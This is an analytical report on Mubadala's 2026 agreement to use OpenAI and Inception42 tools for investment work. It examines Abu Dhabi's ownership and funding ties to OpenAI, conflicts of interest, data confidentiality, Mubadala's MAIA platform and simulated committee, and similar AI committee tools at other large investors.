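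Solutions+ may also be involved, since its May agreement made it the "lead delivery and client interface" for Inception's AI products across the Mubadala group, according to Channel Post MEA. If that covers tools built on OpenAI's models, Mubadala's analysts might deal mostly with group colleagues, who would install the system and answer questions about it. Fewer outsiders would then need to handle the files directly, although the files would still have to be processed on whichever machines run the models.

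## Ownership and funding ties between Abu Dhabi and OpenAI

Mubadala had links to OpenAI before it signed the November agreement. It co-founded MGX, which owns OpenAI shares. MGX's other co-founder, G42, is the parent company of Inception42 and OpenAI's partner in a large UAE data centre. In the week of the signings, OpenAI was trying to raise at least $20 billion and expected much of it to come from Abu Dhabi.

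### MGX's shares in OpenAI

Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, a government body, created MGX in 2024, according to Mubadala's (2025) annual results. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) dates the idea for MGX to 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

Mubadala and MGX are also linked through their executives. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi ran Mubadala's direct investments before he became MGX's first chief executive, and executives from Mubadala and G42 sit on MGX's board. Semafor describes Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's managing director, as one of MGX's "powerful principals". He also sits on Mubadala's main investment committee, so someone with a senior role at an OpenAI shareholder may soon read proposals prepared with the help of OpenAI's technology.

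MGX first bought into OpenAI in 2024, in a funding round that raised $6.6 billion and valued the company at $157 billion, as Trends MENA's *MGX participation confirmed in OpenAI’s US$6.6bn in new funding* reported. MGX invested again in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about eight times as high. The 2024 shares have gained less than that because OpenAI has since issued many new shares, so each old share represents a smaller part of the company.

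The reports on these rounds don't give the size of MGX's stake or Mubadala's economic share of it. MGX also invests for others. To illustrate the scale with invented figures, if MGX owned 1 per cent of OpenAI and Mubadala were entitled to 40 per cent of any gain on those shares, Mubadala's part would be worth $5 billion, only about 1.3 per cent of its portfolio.

MGX has also backed two of OpenAI's main rivals, Anthropic and xAI, and it co-led Anthropic's funding round in February 2026. Its investment chief sees no conflict in this because he expects OpenAI to win with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics. The November agreements fit that division badly because Mubadala and ADNOC are large organisations buying AI for their staff, the market where he expects Anthropic to win.

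Abu Dhabi's stakes in OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic, weaken the suspicion that it had to choose OpenAI for the Mubadala agreement to protect its investment. It could have justified an agreement with Anthropic in a similar way, as buying from a company it partly owned.

### Stargate UAE

G42's tie to OpenAI is Stargate UAE, a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The two companies announced the project in May 2025 with the American technology companies Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. G42 was to build the site, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. The full site would draw one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the partners expected the first 200 megawatts to come online in 2026.

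The November announcements don't establish whether that first part is running. The Abu Dhabi Government's permit project uses in-country inference, but OpenAI could be using other G42 buildings for this. In October, OpenAI was negotiating for additional computing capacity from the UAE, according to a person who spoke to CNBC, cited in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI had told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030.

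With Stargate, money can flow between the same parties in several directions. MGX pays OpenAI for shares, OpenAI needs computing capacity that G42 builds, and Abu Dhabi institutions pay OpenAI and a G42 subsidiary for software. Each payment may make sense on its own, but rising OpenAI sales in Abu Dhabi are weaker evidence of demand because some of the buyers also have an interest in OpenAI's success.

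### OpenAI's fundraising in autumn 2026

OpenAI had last raised money in March 2026, when investors put in $122 billion and valued it at $852 billion, including the new cash. The autumn round was much smaller but harder to fill:

- In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.
- By 5 October, MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might contribute up to $10 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, reported that OpenAI was presenting the price as fixed. Normally, a lead investor negotiates it.
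- On 22 October, OpenAI asked for signatures by the end of the following week. Some investors had objected to the price, and it had come down to $1.25 trillion. UAE investors were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm.
- By 31 October, two days before the Abu Dhabi signings, the target was down to about $20 billion. Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*.
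- On 6 November, four days after the signings, OpenAI closed the first $11 billion. SoftBank and MGX took part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

The day after the signings, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) still gave a range of $20–30 billion for the possible round. Reuters also gave a starting valuation of $1.5 trillion, higher than in the other reports.

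Abu Dhabi's part in the round grew as other investors hesitated. According to 界面新闻's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report from the day of the first close, a UAE group that included MGX was expected to be the largest investor, committing several billion dollars. SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions. Even the full $10 billion that MGX had discussed would have bought slightly less than 0.8 per cent of OpenAI, so the UAE's large role in the round brought it little ownership.

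Anthropic's planned share listing made OpenAI's task harder because it gave investors another large AI company to buy and a price to compare with OpenAI's. In early November some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier hopes of roughly $2 trillion. Anthropic listed later that month at $1.5 trillion and raised more than $100 billion. MGX holds shares in both companies, so the listing gave it a market price for its Anthropic stake while it was helping to set a private price for OpenAI.

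OpenAI's funding round was still open at the start of December. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that the company had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time. OpenAI had also moved its listing to the first half of 2027. On 12 November, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gave a higher figure, based on a social media post that cited CNBC. That figure may include promises made after the first close, but the later and fuller account supports $11 billion.

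Nobody has reported that Mubadala itself invested. MGX is the only Abu Dhabi investor named in these accounts, both among the participants in the first close and among the investors the Financial Times expected in the full round. However, "UAE funds" is plural, so Mubadala could be an unnamed one. Its indirect interest through MGX is much better established.

### Why the parties may have signed

The simplest explanation for the agreement is that Mubadala wanted a useful tool. Its teams have to read documents from many companies, and OpenAI is an obvious supplier. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualised enterprise revenue had doubled, so many organisations with no stake in OpenAI are also buying from it. Inception42 already sold software for investors.

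A crown prince's presence, however, would be unusual for an ordinary purchase. None of the parties has described a competition between suppliers, and one of the two suppliers Mubadala signed with belongs to its partner in MGX. The tool may still be a good choice, but Mubadala's decision is weaker evidence of the tool's quality than the same decision by an unconnected investor would be.

Others may suspect that one side did the other a favour connected with the fundraising. Abu Dhabi's institutions could have helped OpenAI by becoming prominent customers in a week when it needed to reassure investors, or OpenAI could have offered its engineers and local computing on good terms to a government whose funds were about to become its largest new backers.

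The dates fit this suspicion very well, because OpenAI's deadline for signatures, the cut in the target, the Abu Dhabi ceremony and the first close all came within eight days. The reported talks on computing capacity are better evidence, since they suggest that OpenAI was discussing money and business with the UAE at the same time. A financial adviser also told the Financial Times about "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, which include MGX.

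These facts are still compatible with two separate sets of talks. The fundraising lasted from September to at least the start of December, so any agreement signed in Abu Dhabi that autumn would have overlapped with it. Altman's trip could explain much of the rest. ADIPEC's organisers had fixed its dates in advance, and a chief executive who flies in to speak has reason to sign contracts and see investors on the same visit. The government partnership had also begun months before this round, and MGX had been buying OpenAI shares since 2024 without needing a Mubadala contract.

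Timing alone does not show that one deal was a condition of another. Better evidence would be a clause in the funding documents that mentions the contracts, a price far from what other customers pay, or testimony from someone who negotiated both. None of these has become public. Even a software contract worth $100 million a year would be small beside an investment of several billion, so it would be an odd condition for either side to insist on. The publicity might have been worth more to OpenAI than the payments.

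The third possibility is that the agreement is part of a government plan to spread AI through Abu Dhabi's institutions. This explanation has the most direct support because the government has announced such a plan. Stanciuc reported that it wants to become the world's first "AI-native" government, and the agreement between OpenAI and Inception42 extends to schools and businesses. A state council created MGX, and the government owns Mubadala and ADNOC, the two institutions that signed as customers alongside it. An editorial in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, presented the agreements as an example of advanced technology and reliable government strengthening each other.

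According to Khan, Mubadala's September arrangement with Together AI fits the same plan, especially as the American company is opening an office in Abu Dhabi. Mubadala was already helping to bring AI companies to the emirate before it signed with OpenAI, and was working with more than one supplier.

A state plan explains the ceremony and the choice of partners better than an ordinary purchase does, but it explains the three tasks Mubadala named less well, since an investor would want AI for those anyway. Most likely, the government encouraged its institutions to adopt AI from a partner it already knew, and Mubadala picked a use that suited it. How hard the government pushed matters for judging the result, because a team given a tool as part of a national programme may keep it and say little even if it fails, whereas a team that asked for the tool would usually drop it.

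### Relying on a company that Mubadala partly owns

Mubadala may use OpenAI's product to help value companies, including OpenAI itself, which would create a conflict of interest. Owning shares in a supplier is otherwise common and mostly harmless, as when a pension fund that owns Microsoft shares writes its letters in Word.

If an analyst used an OpenAI model to value Mubadala's indirect stake in OpenAI, the model would have to forecast sales, costs and competition for a company that lost about $13.5 billion on its operations in a single quarter, according to the Financial Times. If training had biased the model even slightly in OpenAI's favor, the error could be large. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is about 36 times the $35 billion of revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026. At that multiple, raising the forecast of future revenue by a tenth would add $125 billion to the valuation.

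Mubadala can test whether OpenAI's models have such a bias. Its staff could give a model an AI company's accounts under the real name, then under a rival's name, then with no name. If the valuation changes with the name, the model is responding to something other than the accounts. The test is imperfect because a model may recognise a company from its figures, but it takes little work, and the staff could repeat it whenever OpenAI changes the model.

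The price investors just set for OpenAI is a less reliable substitute for a model's opinion on Mubadala's holding than such a price would be elsewhere. OpenAI proposed the price itself, and Abu Dhabi's own funds were expected to be the largest buyers, so Mubadala would partly be checking its valuation against a decision by its own affiliate. The price does have some independence, because the other investors forced it down from $1.4 trillion. But two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved. A listing in 2027 would mostly solve this problem, because thousands of unconnected buyers and sellers would then set the price every day.

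The simplest remedy is to keep OpenAI's models away from work on OpenAI, and perhaps on its close rivals too, since a model biased towards its maker could do as much harm by undervaluing Anthropic as by overvaluing OpenAI. Mubadala could give those cases to people or to another supplier's model at little cost, because they are a small part of a portfolio that includes schools, power plants and property. It is hard to decide which other companies to exclude. A software company may buy from OpenAI, compete with it and fear it at once, and its value depends heavily on how good OpenAI's next products are.

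Mubadala's stake in OpenAI gives it only a tiny direct financial reason to keep a poor tool, although there is also a worry that ownership would make it slow to abandon one. On the invented figures above, Mubadala effectively owns 0.4 per cent of OpenAI. If it paid OpenAI $50 million a year, and investors valued that revenue at the same 36 times, OpenAI's value would rise by about $1.8 billion and Mubadala's share by about $7 million. That single paper gain would not justify paying $50 million every year for bad analysis.

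Personal and political reasons could matter more. An executive who helped MGX back OpenAI may not want to report that its product disappoints, and the crown prince's presence at the signing could add political pressure. Mubadala could reduce this pressure by having people who worked on neither deal compare the tool with its competitors, and by agreeing beforehand what result would end the contract.

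### Confidential papers about OpenAI's rivals

The second concern is that OpenAI might learn its rivals' confidential information. A company seeking investment shows prospective investors information it hides from competitors, such as its profit on each customer, what it pays for chips and when its next product will be ready. If Mubadala's staff put a rival's documents into an OpenAI system, that information would pass through machines that run OpenAI's software.

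Mubadala has reasons to hold such papers. Its executives on MGX's board may see reports on Anthropic and xAI, and it works with Together AI, which competes with OpenAI by selling access to other developers' models. Anthropic must publish regular accounts now that it is listed, but these won't include its plans for future models or its prices for individual customers.

OpenAI usually addresses concerns about customer data through its contracts. Under its standard terms in 2025, it did not train models on business customers' data unless they agreed. It normally kept data sent through its API for 30 days to check for abuse, then deleted it, and approved customers could ask it to keep nothing. Terms can change and large customers negotiate their own, but Mubadala could probably use its bargaining power to get at least these protections.

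A ban on training addresses the most discussed risk, that a model might later repeat a secret to someone else. It does not by itself prevent an employee from reading a stored file during an abuse investigation, or a thief from stealing it. Retaining no data reduces both risks, but it may be awkward for AI agents, because an agent that works on a purchase for several weeks needs its earlier notes. Mubadala could store those notes on its own machines and send the model only the pages it needs for each step.

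OpenAI also has a strong commercial reason not to misuse the files it receives. Its business customers include many companies that compete with one another, and one proven case of spying on their files could cost it far more than any secret was worth. Deliberate misuse therefore seems unlikely. This is less reassuring for the rival, because it did not choose OpenAI as a supplier and may never learn that its papers went there.

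Running OpenAI's models in the UAE would not by itself keep requests from the company's staff. A separate deployment would give more protection, because the models would run where OpenAI's staff cannot see the requests. In 2025 Microsoft offered OpenAI's models through its own cloud and promised not to pass customers' prompts to OpenAI. OpenAI had also released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, although these were weaker than its best models.

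Mubadala would still need permission under any of these arrangements, since sending papers to a software supplier may break a confidentiality agreement even if nobody there opens them. Mubadala could ask sellers for consent, and most school operators or property companies would have little reason to refuse. An AI company that competes with OpenAI might well refuse, or hold back its most sensitive pages. Mubadala would then know less about the company than a rival bidder that had promised to keep the papers away from OpenAI.

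## What Mubadala says about the AI it already uses

Mubadala had been using AI in its investment committee for well over a year when it signed with OpenAI. Almost everything publicly known about these tools comes from its own executives, mainly in short onstage conversations at conferences. They have published no measurements.

### From a promise to a platform

Chief executive Khaldoon Al Mubarak announced the first tool in December 2024. Kamel (2024), in *Mubadala to have an AI member on its investment committee in 2025*, reported that the committee would have an AI member from 1 January 2025. It would offer a view on every decision but would not help make decisions "for the time being". Al Mubarak called it a "co-pilot" that Mubadala had spent the previous year developing. He also promised that AI would be part of everything Mubadala did by the end of 2025, including accounting and administration.

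In July 2025 Al Mubarak told an audience in Pittsburgh that the copilot now sat with the committee, and that both the members and the teams pitching to them interacted with it directly, according to The Circuit's *Mubadala’s Khaldoon Al Mubarak touts fund’s ‘AI copilot’ at conference in Pittsburgh*. He spoke of "almost one year of implementation", although the AI member had been due to start only about six months earlier. His deputy, Waleed Al Muhairi, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that Mubadala had created it over the past nine months, which points to a start in spring 2025. The two men may have counted from different events, such as the first prototype and the first version that the committee found useful.

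Al Mubarak gave the fullest account in December 2025, when he returned to the conference where he had made his promise. The Milken Institute's transcript, *Michael Milken in Conversation with His Excellency Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*, covers a platform called "Maya", simulated versions of the committee's members, and an AI observer on Mubadala's board. Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Accelerates AI Strategy with Major Economic Ramifications* spells the platform's name MAIA and quotes him calling it proprietary. His interviewer at the conference, an old friend and an early investor in Mubadala Capital, asked whether staff had resisted the system but did not ask how often it made mistakes.

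The next public step was the May 2026 partnership under which Solutions+ installs Inception's AI across the group. Solutions+ presented it as a way to turn trials into working systems, with ready-made connections to Oracle's business software, which companies use for jobs like accounting, purchasing and payroll. The statement does not mention MAIA or investment work, so the partnership is better evidence that Inception's products were spreading through Mubadala's offices than that they had reached its investment teams.

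### MAIA from sourcing to the committee

Al Mubarak said that Mubadala uses MAIA at every stage from finding an investment to the committee's decision, but he didn't explain what it does at each one. Other remarks cover some of what he left out, and the rest of this account is inference from how investors normally work.

Mubadala uses AI to screen deals at the sourcing stage, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala says needs more compute to power AI push* (2025). Screening a school operator, for example, could mean comparing its size, location and debts with what Mubadala wants to buy. No executive has said whether MAIA also searches for companies that nobody has offered to Mubadala.

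During analysis and due diligence, a team would need answers from the seller's documents, such as how fast the rent rises. MAIA could find the relevant clauses and help draft the investment memo, in which the team makes its case. Al Mubarak said executives use the platform heavily at these stages, but the public accounts include no example of a problem it found.

The AI's work for the committee is much clearer. Al Muhairi, who sits on it, said that members feed investment memos to the AI member. It began at about the level of an associate, a fairly junior analyst, and was good at summaries. It also checked the "football field", a chart that shows the range of values each valuation method gives for a company. Suppose a school operator is valued at $0.9–1.1 billion based on the prices of similar listed companies, $0.85–1.05 billion based on recent sales of similar companies, and $1.0–1.3 billion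 based on the team's own forecast. If the team wants to pay $1.25 billion, only its own forecast supports the price, which a committee member reading ten memos in an evening might miss.

By January 2026 members could talk to the system instead of typing, and tell it to argue against the team's proposal. Al Muhairi thought its potential was clear but called it "not incredible yet". His account is more useful than his chief executive's broader praise because he named specific tasks and admitted a limit.

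Semafor reported that Mubadala also uses AI to monitor assets it owns, but it is unclear whether that AI is MAIA. Al Mubarak described MAIA's role only up to the committee's decision, so a separate tool may do the monitoring.

Semafor also listed making investment decisions among Mubadala's uses of AI, which is probably shorthand for helping to make them. A few days earlier, Al Mubarak had said that the simulated committee was not making decisions "at the moment", and added "thank God". "At the moment" and his earlier "for the time being" both leave open the possibility that it will later.

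### The simulated committee and the contrarian agent

Each digital twin is an AI agent that imitates one member of the investment committee. In December 2025, Al Mubarak showed a video describing agents that represent each member's persona and "focal areas", then hold a simulated discussion of a proposal. He said the twins reflect how members think and decide, and the questions they usually ask.

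Mubadala hasn't explained how it built the twins. The simplest method would be to give one language model different instructions for each member, along with that member's past questions. The chief legal officer's twin might generate a question about whether a school's licence survives a change of owner, and the finance chief's twin might generate one about how the company would repay its debts if enrolment fell by 10 per cent. The program would then pass each twin's answer to the others to respond to.

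A team could rehearse by running its proposal past the twins a week before the meeting to find out which questions it can't answer. The real committee would then spend less time sending people away for missing figures. But teams might learn to write for the simulation. If a twin always asked about debt and never about teachers' pay, every memo would cover debt better but still say little about pay.

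A twin built from a member's past questions would reproduce that person's blind spots along with their expertise. It might also keep asking the same questions after the real member had learned from a bad investment.

The contrarian agent's job is to argue against a proposal. In December 2025, Al Mubarak said both that Mubadala was creating it and that Mubadala now had it. A month later, Al Muhairi said the AI member could now argue the opposite case. This new ability may be the contrarian agent or an early version of it.

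Such an agent could be useful in a meeting that the chief executive leads, because a junior analyst may worry that attacking a proposal the chief executive likes will harm their chances of promotion. But if an agent produces objections to every proposal, even good ones, the fact that it objects gives the committee no information. The committee has to judge each argument on its content. Someone can check the accounts to see whether two customers provide 60 per cent of a company's revenue, for example, while a warning that competition may increase applies to nearly every company.

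### What a simulated committee can add

Committees can improve decisions by averaging out their members' errors or by having a member raise a point that the others missed. The twins look much weaker at averaging out errors than at raising missed points.

Suppose that n people each estimate what a company is worth. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's mistake reveals nothing about another's, while 1 means that everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

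σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding people shrinks the second part, (1 − ρ)/n, but not the first. The table gives the result as a share of one person's error variance.

| Number of judgements | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.475 | 0.825 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.45 | 0.817 |

If one person's typical error (the standard deviation, or square root of the variance) is $100 million, averaging eight independent estimates reduces it to about $35 million. If the eight people's errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to about $91 million, much worse than the roughly $71 million from averaging two independent estimates.

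Eight agents that run on one language model could easily make highly correlated errors, because they would share the same training and read the same memo. If the model misreads the rent clause, the legal twin and the finance twin will probably both start from the wrong rent, however different their personalities sound. Adding agents would help very little. At a correlation of 0.8, the table shows barely any change between eight twins and 12, the number of committee members listed in Universal Asset Owners' *Mubadala Investment Company* (2026).

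The figure of 0.8 is only an example, since Mubadala has not published the correlation between its agents. The human committee's members aren't independent either, because they work for the same institution, read the same memos and may defer to the same chief executive. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, averaging twelve estimates would still leave 45 per cent of one person's error variance. The formula also leaves out any average error that the estimates share. If they all tend to be $50 million too high, their average will be too.

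The case for the twins is much stronger for finding neglected questions, because one good question is enough. Suppose the twins ask 40 questions about the school company and the team has already answered 38. Of the other two, one is irrelevant and one leads an analyst to discover that the rent rises by 5 per cent a year. The committee can now lower its offer, and the correlation between the 40 questions hardly matters. Telling each agent to cover a different subject should help, even when every agent runs on the same model.

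The drawback is the time staff spend on useless questions. Mubadala could measure both the benefit and the wasted time by having the twins submit their questions before each meeting, then recording which ones the real members didn't ask and which led to a change in price or terms. It could also ask a single agent for 40 questions on the same memo. If that list were just as good, the twins' personalities would be adding little to the analysis.

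### What the thousand transactions might be

Al Mubarak said in December 2025 that Mubadala had put over a thousand transactions through MAIA in 12 months. Global SWF counted 40 Mubadala transactions in 2025, worth $32.7 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala was everywhere in 2025* (2026). Global SWF counted only 324 for all sovereign wealth funds combined, so Al Mubarak must have been counting something much broader than the deals in its data.

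| What a "transaction" might be | Why there could be a thousand | What the number would then measure |
|---|---|---|
| A proposal that Mubadala considered | Investors reject most proposals; 40 out of 1,000 is 4 per cent | Use of MAIA in screening and analysis |
| Any completed dealing, including small ones | Sales, loans, extra money for companies it already owns, and commitments to outside funds | Use in routine business |
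| An old deal that staff put through MAIA | Mubadala has more than two decades of records | The amount of material for building or testing the tool |

In the transcript, Al Mubarak referred to transactions that Mubadala "has done", which, read literally, suggests they were completed. This is possible if he included small ones. Mubadala has a second committee that approves transactions within a financial threshold, according to the Milken Institute's *Waleed Al Mokarrab Al Muhairi*. Each of the Abu Dhabi Investment Council's commitments to outside fund managers, which Aletihad (2026) put at $19 billion in total for 2025, could also count as a transaction.

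But a thousand completed purchases would be surprisingly small. The $39 billion Mubadala invested in 2025 would average $39 million per purchase, compared with about $818 million for the 40 deals Global SWF counted.

Global SWF's $32.7 billion doesn't fit within Mubadala's $39 billion either if Mubadala's figure includes the Council's $19 billion, because that leaves only $20 billion for everything else. Global SWF may have counted money from Mubadala's clients or partners as Mubadala's own. EnterpriseAM's examples of Mubadala's AI spending include funding rounds of $1.4 billion for the American company Crusoe and $150 million for Anaconda, but those amounts are the totals raised from all investors.

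Al Mubarak was most likely speaking loosely and including proposals at every stage, perhaps with some small dealings. A thousand a year is about four every working day. The main committee's members, who also run Mubadala's businesses, could hardly discuss that many, so most of the thousand probably never reached them. The number is decent evidence that staff use MAIA often, but it is little help in judging how many major decisions the platform affected, and it doesn't show whether the platform improved them.

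### Whether the tools have helped

In the same conversation, Al Mubarak said that MAIA's net effect was "difficult to quantify at the moment". He was right if he meant investment returns. Suppose yearly returns on individual deals typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points, MAIA adds one point to the average, and Mubadala compares 40 deals made with MAIA with 40 similar ones made without it. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 3.4 points, enough to hide the improvement. For the one-point gain to be twice the typical chance difference, each group would need about 1,800 deals. At 40 deals a year, each group would take 45 years to fill.

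Other effects are much easier to measure. Mubadala could count the hours a team spends on a memo, or give MAIA old contracts with known problems and see how many it finds. With a thousand transactions, it could learn a lot within a year. Mubadala may have done this privately, but Al Mubarak didn't cite any such result when the subject came up.

He relied on his colleagues' opinions instead, saying that any executive at Mubadala would call MAIA an invaluable tool. These opinions are weak evidence because of how he introduced MAIA. He described the choice for staff to Milken as "either on board or you're not", and said that those who resisted always thanked him later. At a financial institution he didn't name, he refused to attend board meetings until its AI system was running, even though managers had raised concerns about governance and regulation. Staff may sincerely like MAIA, but with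 such a chief executive they would also have good reason to keep quiet if they didn't.

His pressure may still have been useful, because people have to use a tool before it can help them, and new software often slows work down before it speeds it up. In a February 2025 essay for the World Economic Forum, Mubadala described investors' use of AI as still in its infancy and mostly a way to make staff more efficient. Efficiency is a more modest benefit than better investment decisions, and it fits the tasks Al Muhairi described.

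### What OpenAI could add or replace

All three uses in the November agreement overlap with work Mubadala said it was already doing with AI. Investment analysis and risk assessment are part of due diligence, and opportunity identification is close to what Al Mubarak called origination. The agreement therefore looks more like an upgrade of existing tools than Mubadala's first attempt to use AI for these tasks. This is an inference, since none of the parties has explained how OpenAI's technology will relate to MAIA.

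Al Mubarak said that Mubadala did most of the work on its tools in-house, with "a couple" of important technical partners, whom he did not name. The in-house work was almost certainly on the software around the language model, such as the links to Mubadala's files, the instructions for each agent and the screens that staff use. Training a leading language model takes far more computing power and specialised staff than an investor normally has, so one of the partners probably supplied the model.

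That partner could already have been OpenAI, directly or through another company. G42's BoardNavigator, a 2024 tool for company boards, ran on OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud, according to GCC Business News. Inception's procurement software used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama, according to Zawya's *G42 accelerates procurement efficiency by 40% with new AI-powered tool from Inception*. Inception also helped Mubadala build an AI tool that monitors corporate governance, which Mubadala has sold to three other companies. These links don't show which model MAIA uses, but they make it less likely that Mubadala is entirely new to OpenAI's technology.

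OpenAI's most useful contribution may be computing power inside the UAE. Aidan Millar, Mubadala's head of AI enablement, told Semafor in December 2025 that Mubadala needed local computing for compliance reasons and that the shortage was a bottleneck. "We needed it yesterday," he said. He expected Mubadala to be among the first users of Stargate UAE, and Al Mubarak expected the first part of the site to be ready in the third quarter of 2026, just before the agreement with OpenAI.

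Given Millar's remarks, it also matters less that the official text in Gulf News doesn't mention in-country inference for Mubadala. If Mubadala's compliance rules still require local computing, the contract very probably provides for it, at least for sensitive files.

Engineers could improve MAIA by replacing only the model that reads the memos, without changing how the system looks to staff. A newer model could help with long contracts or with tasks that take several steps, such as tracing a company's debts through its subsidiaries' accounts. But instructions written for one model can work badly with another, and the digital twins would be especially hard to check, since a new model might imitate the same executive differently.

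OpenAI and Inception42 could also add agents for tasks other than the committee's papers. In May, Aletihad (2026) reported that Inception was introducing an agent product called InceptionClaw, whose possible uses include financial research. Such an agent could look for new filings about a company every night and update the team's spreadsheet. MAIA may already do some of this.

Using OpenAI's model only for the contrarian agent would be a smaller and possibly better change. If the other agents run on a different company's model, their errors might be less correlated with the contrarian's. By the earlier formula, two judgements with a correlation of 0.4 have a lower error variance than twelve with a correlation of 0.8. The two companies' models would probably still share many errors, because they learn from much of the same public text. Mubadala could measure the overlap on its old deals before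 paying for a second supplier.

Mubadala seems unlikely to replace MAIA completely. Al Mubarak called the way Mubadala operates and makes decisions its "secret recipe" and gave this as a reason for doing most of the work in-house. If Mubadala moved everything to a supplier's product, it would give up a year or more of development and find it harder to leave that supplier later. Mubadala also sells some of its AI tools, so it would need to agree with OpenAI and Inception42 on who owns anything they build together and who may sell it. Otherwise, a rival fund could buy a product that Mubadala's staff had helped to improve.

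## What other investors report about using AI

Mubadala is one of several large investors that use an AI system to critique proposals before the investment committee votes. Norway's sovereign fund has published the most figures on its use of AI, though these mainly cover trading and staff time. None of these investors has released evidence that AI improved its choice of investments.

### Systems that question the committee

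The system most similar to Mubadala's tools is Ain, which Mubadala's affiliate MGX introduced in 2025 as a voice-enabled observer on its board. According to Aletihad, Ain uses MGX's internal systems and outside data to give recommendations and risk assessments. During a meeting, a director could, for example, ask aloud how much of the portfolio depends on one chip maker and hear an answer.

Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s year-end board meeting for 2025* (2025) reported that by December 2025 MGX was calling Ain its "board and investment committee AI Super-Agent". The name suggests that Ain now also works on individual deals. An observer normally attends without a vote, and MGX hasn't announced any change to that. It also hasn't published an error rate for Ain or an example of a decision that Ain affected. Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, attended the December meeting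 and that month spoke of an AI observer on Mubadala's own board. The two observers may share a design, but neither company has confirmed it.

Advent International, a private equity firm that manages roughly $100 billion, says its "IC Robot" tool (IC stands for investment committee) draws on 13 years of papers that staff wrote for the committee, including papers on deals the firm didn't do. When a new memo arrives, the tool compares the memo's assumptions with that record. *‘Excited and terrified’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a podcast in which James Brocklebank, a senior Advent executive, said the tool might show, for example, that no company of a certain type had ever achieved the forecast profit margin. The tool has no vote and makes no decisions, according to Advent's *‘Complexity is our friend’*.

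Mubadala's digital twins imitate the members of its committee, while Advent's IC Robot uses the outcomes of earlier investments. Advent's approach seems better suited to correcting a habit the whole committee shares, such as expecting margins to rise after every purchase.

Its main limit is how few comparable companies there are. Advent has invested in 19 payments companies since 2008, which is a lot for one firm in one industry. Suppose none of them had reached a certain margin. Even if each had a 15 per cent chance of reaching it, all 19 would miss it about one time in 20, so the record couldn't rule out a chance that high. The committee would have good reason to question a forecast of that margin, but not to dismiss it.

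Rejected deals are harder to learn from. Advent can see what the companies it bought later earned, but it may never see the later accounts of a private company it turned down. The IC Robot therefore probably has a much better record of bad purchases than of missed opportunities.

In remarks published in May 2026, Brocklebank called the tool "extremely powerful" for prompting discussion. In Bain's *Exits, AI, and Asking “What’s Next?” with Advent International’s John Maldonado* (2026), his colleague Maldonado said in August that Advent had started using it only in the previous three months. Brocklebank's praise was probably based on a few meetings, long before results at the companies discussed there could have shown whether the tool was right.

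Mothership (2025) reported that GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, had a prototype of a virtual committee member by July 2025. Batam News Asia added that GIC was testing it in the division that handles bonds and mixed assets, to challenge groupthink. GIC has also demonstrated a "Virtual Investment Committee" and an "Agentic Devil's Advocate" for deals. Bloomberg's *Sovereign Fund GIC Uses AI ‘Devil’s Advocate’ for Dealmaking* reports that staff upload documents on a proposed investment and, about an hour later, receive a summary of the main issues and sample questions a committee member might ask.

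Other investors arrived at a design very similar to Mubadala's, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that committees find questions from the AI useful. But none of these investors has published how often such a question lowered a price or stopped a deal.

### Norway's published figures

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) runs Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign fund, the largest in the world. All 680 employees use AI every day, its chief executive said in an opening statement at a parliamentary hearing in May (Tangen, 2026, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*). About half of the staff build their own tools with Claude, a language model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They use these tools to monitor the 7,000 companies the fund invests in, prepare for meetings with executives and rehearse contract negotiations.

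People still make the investment decisions. NBIM officials expect to let AI agents make some limited decisions under supervision, but not yet, because the tools still make errors, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). AI already has more influence over trading, where it helps staff judge when to trade.

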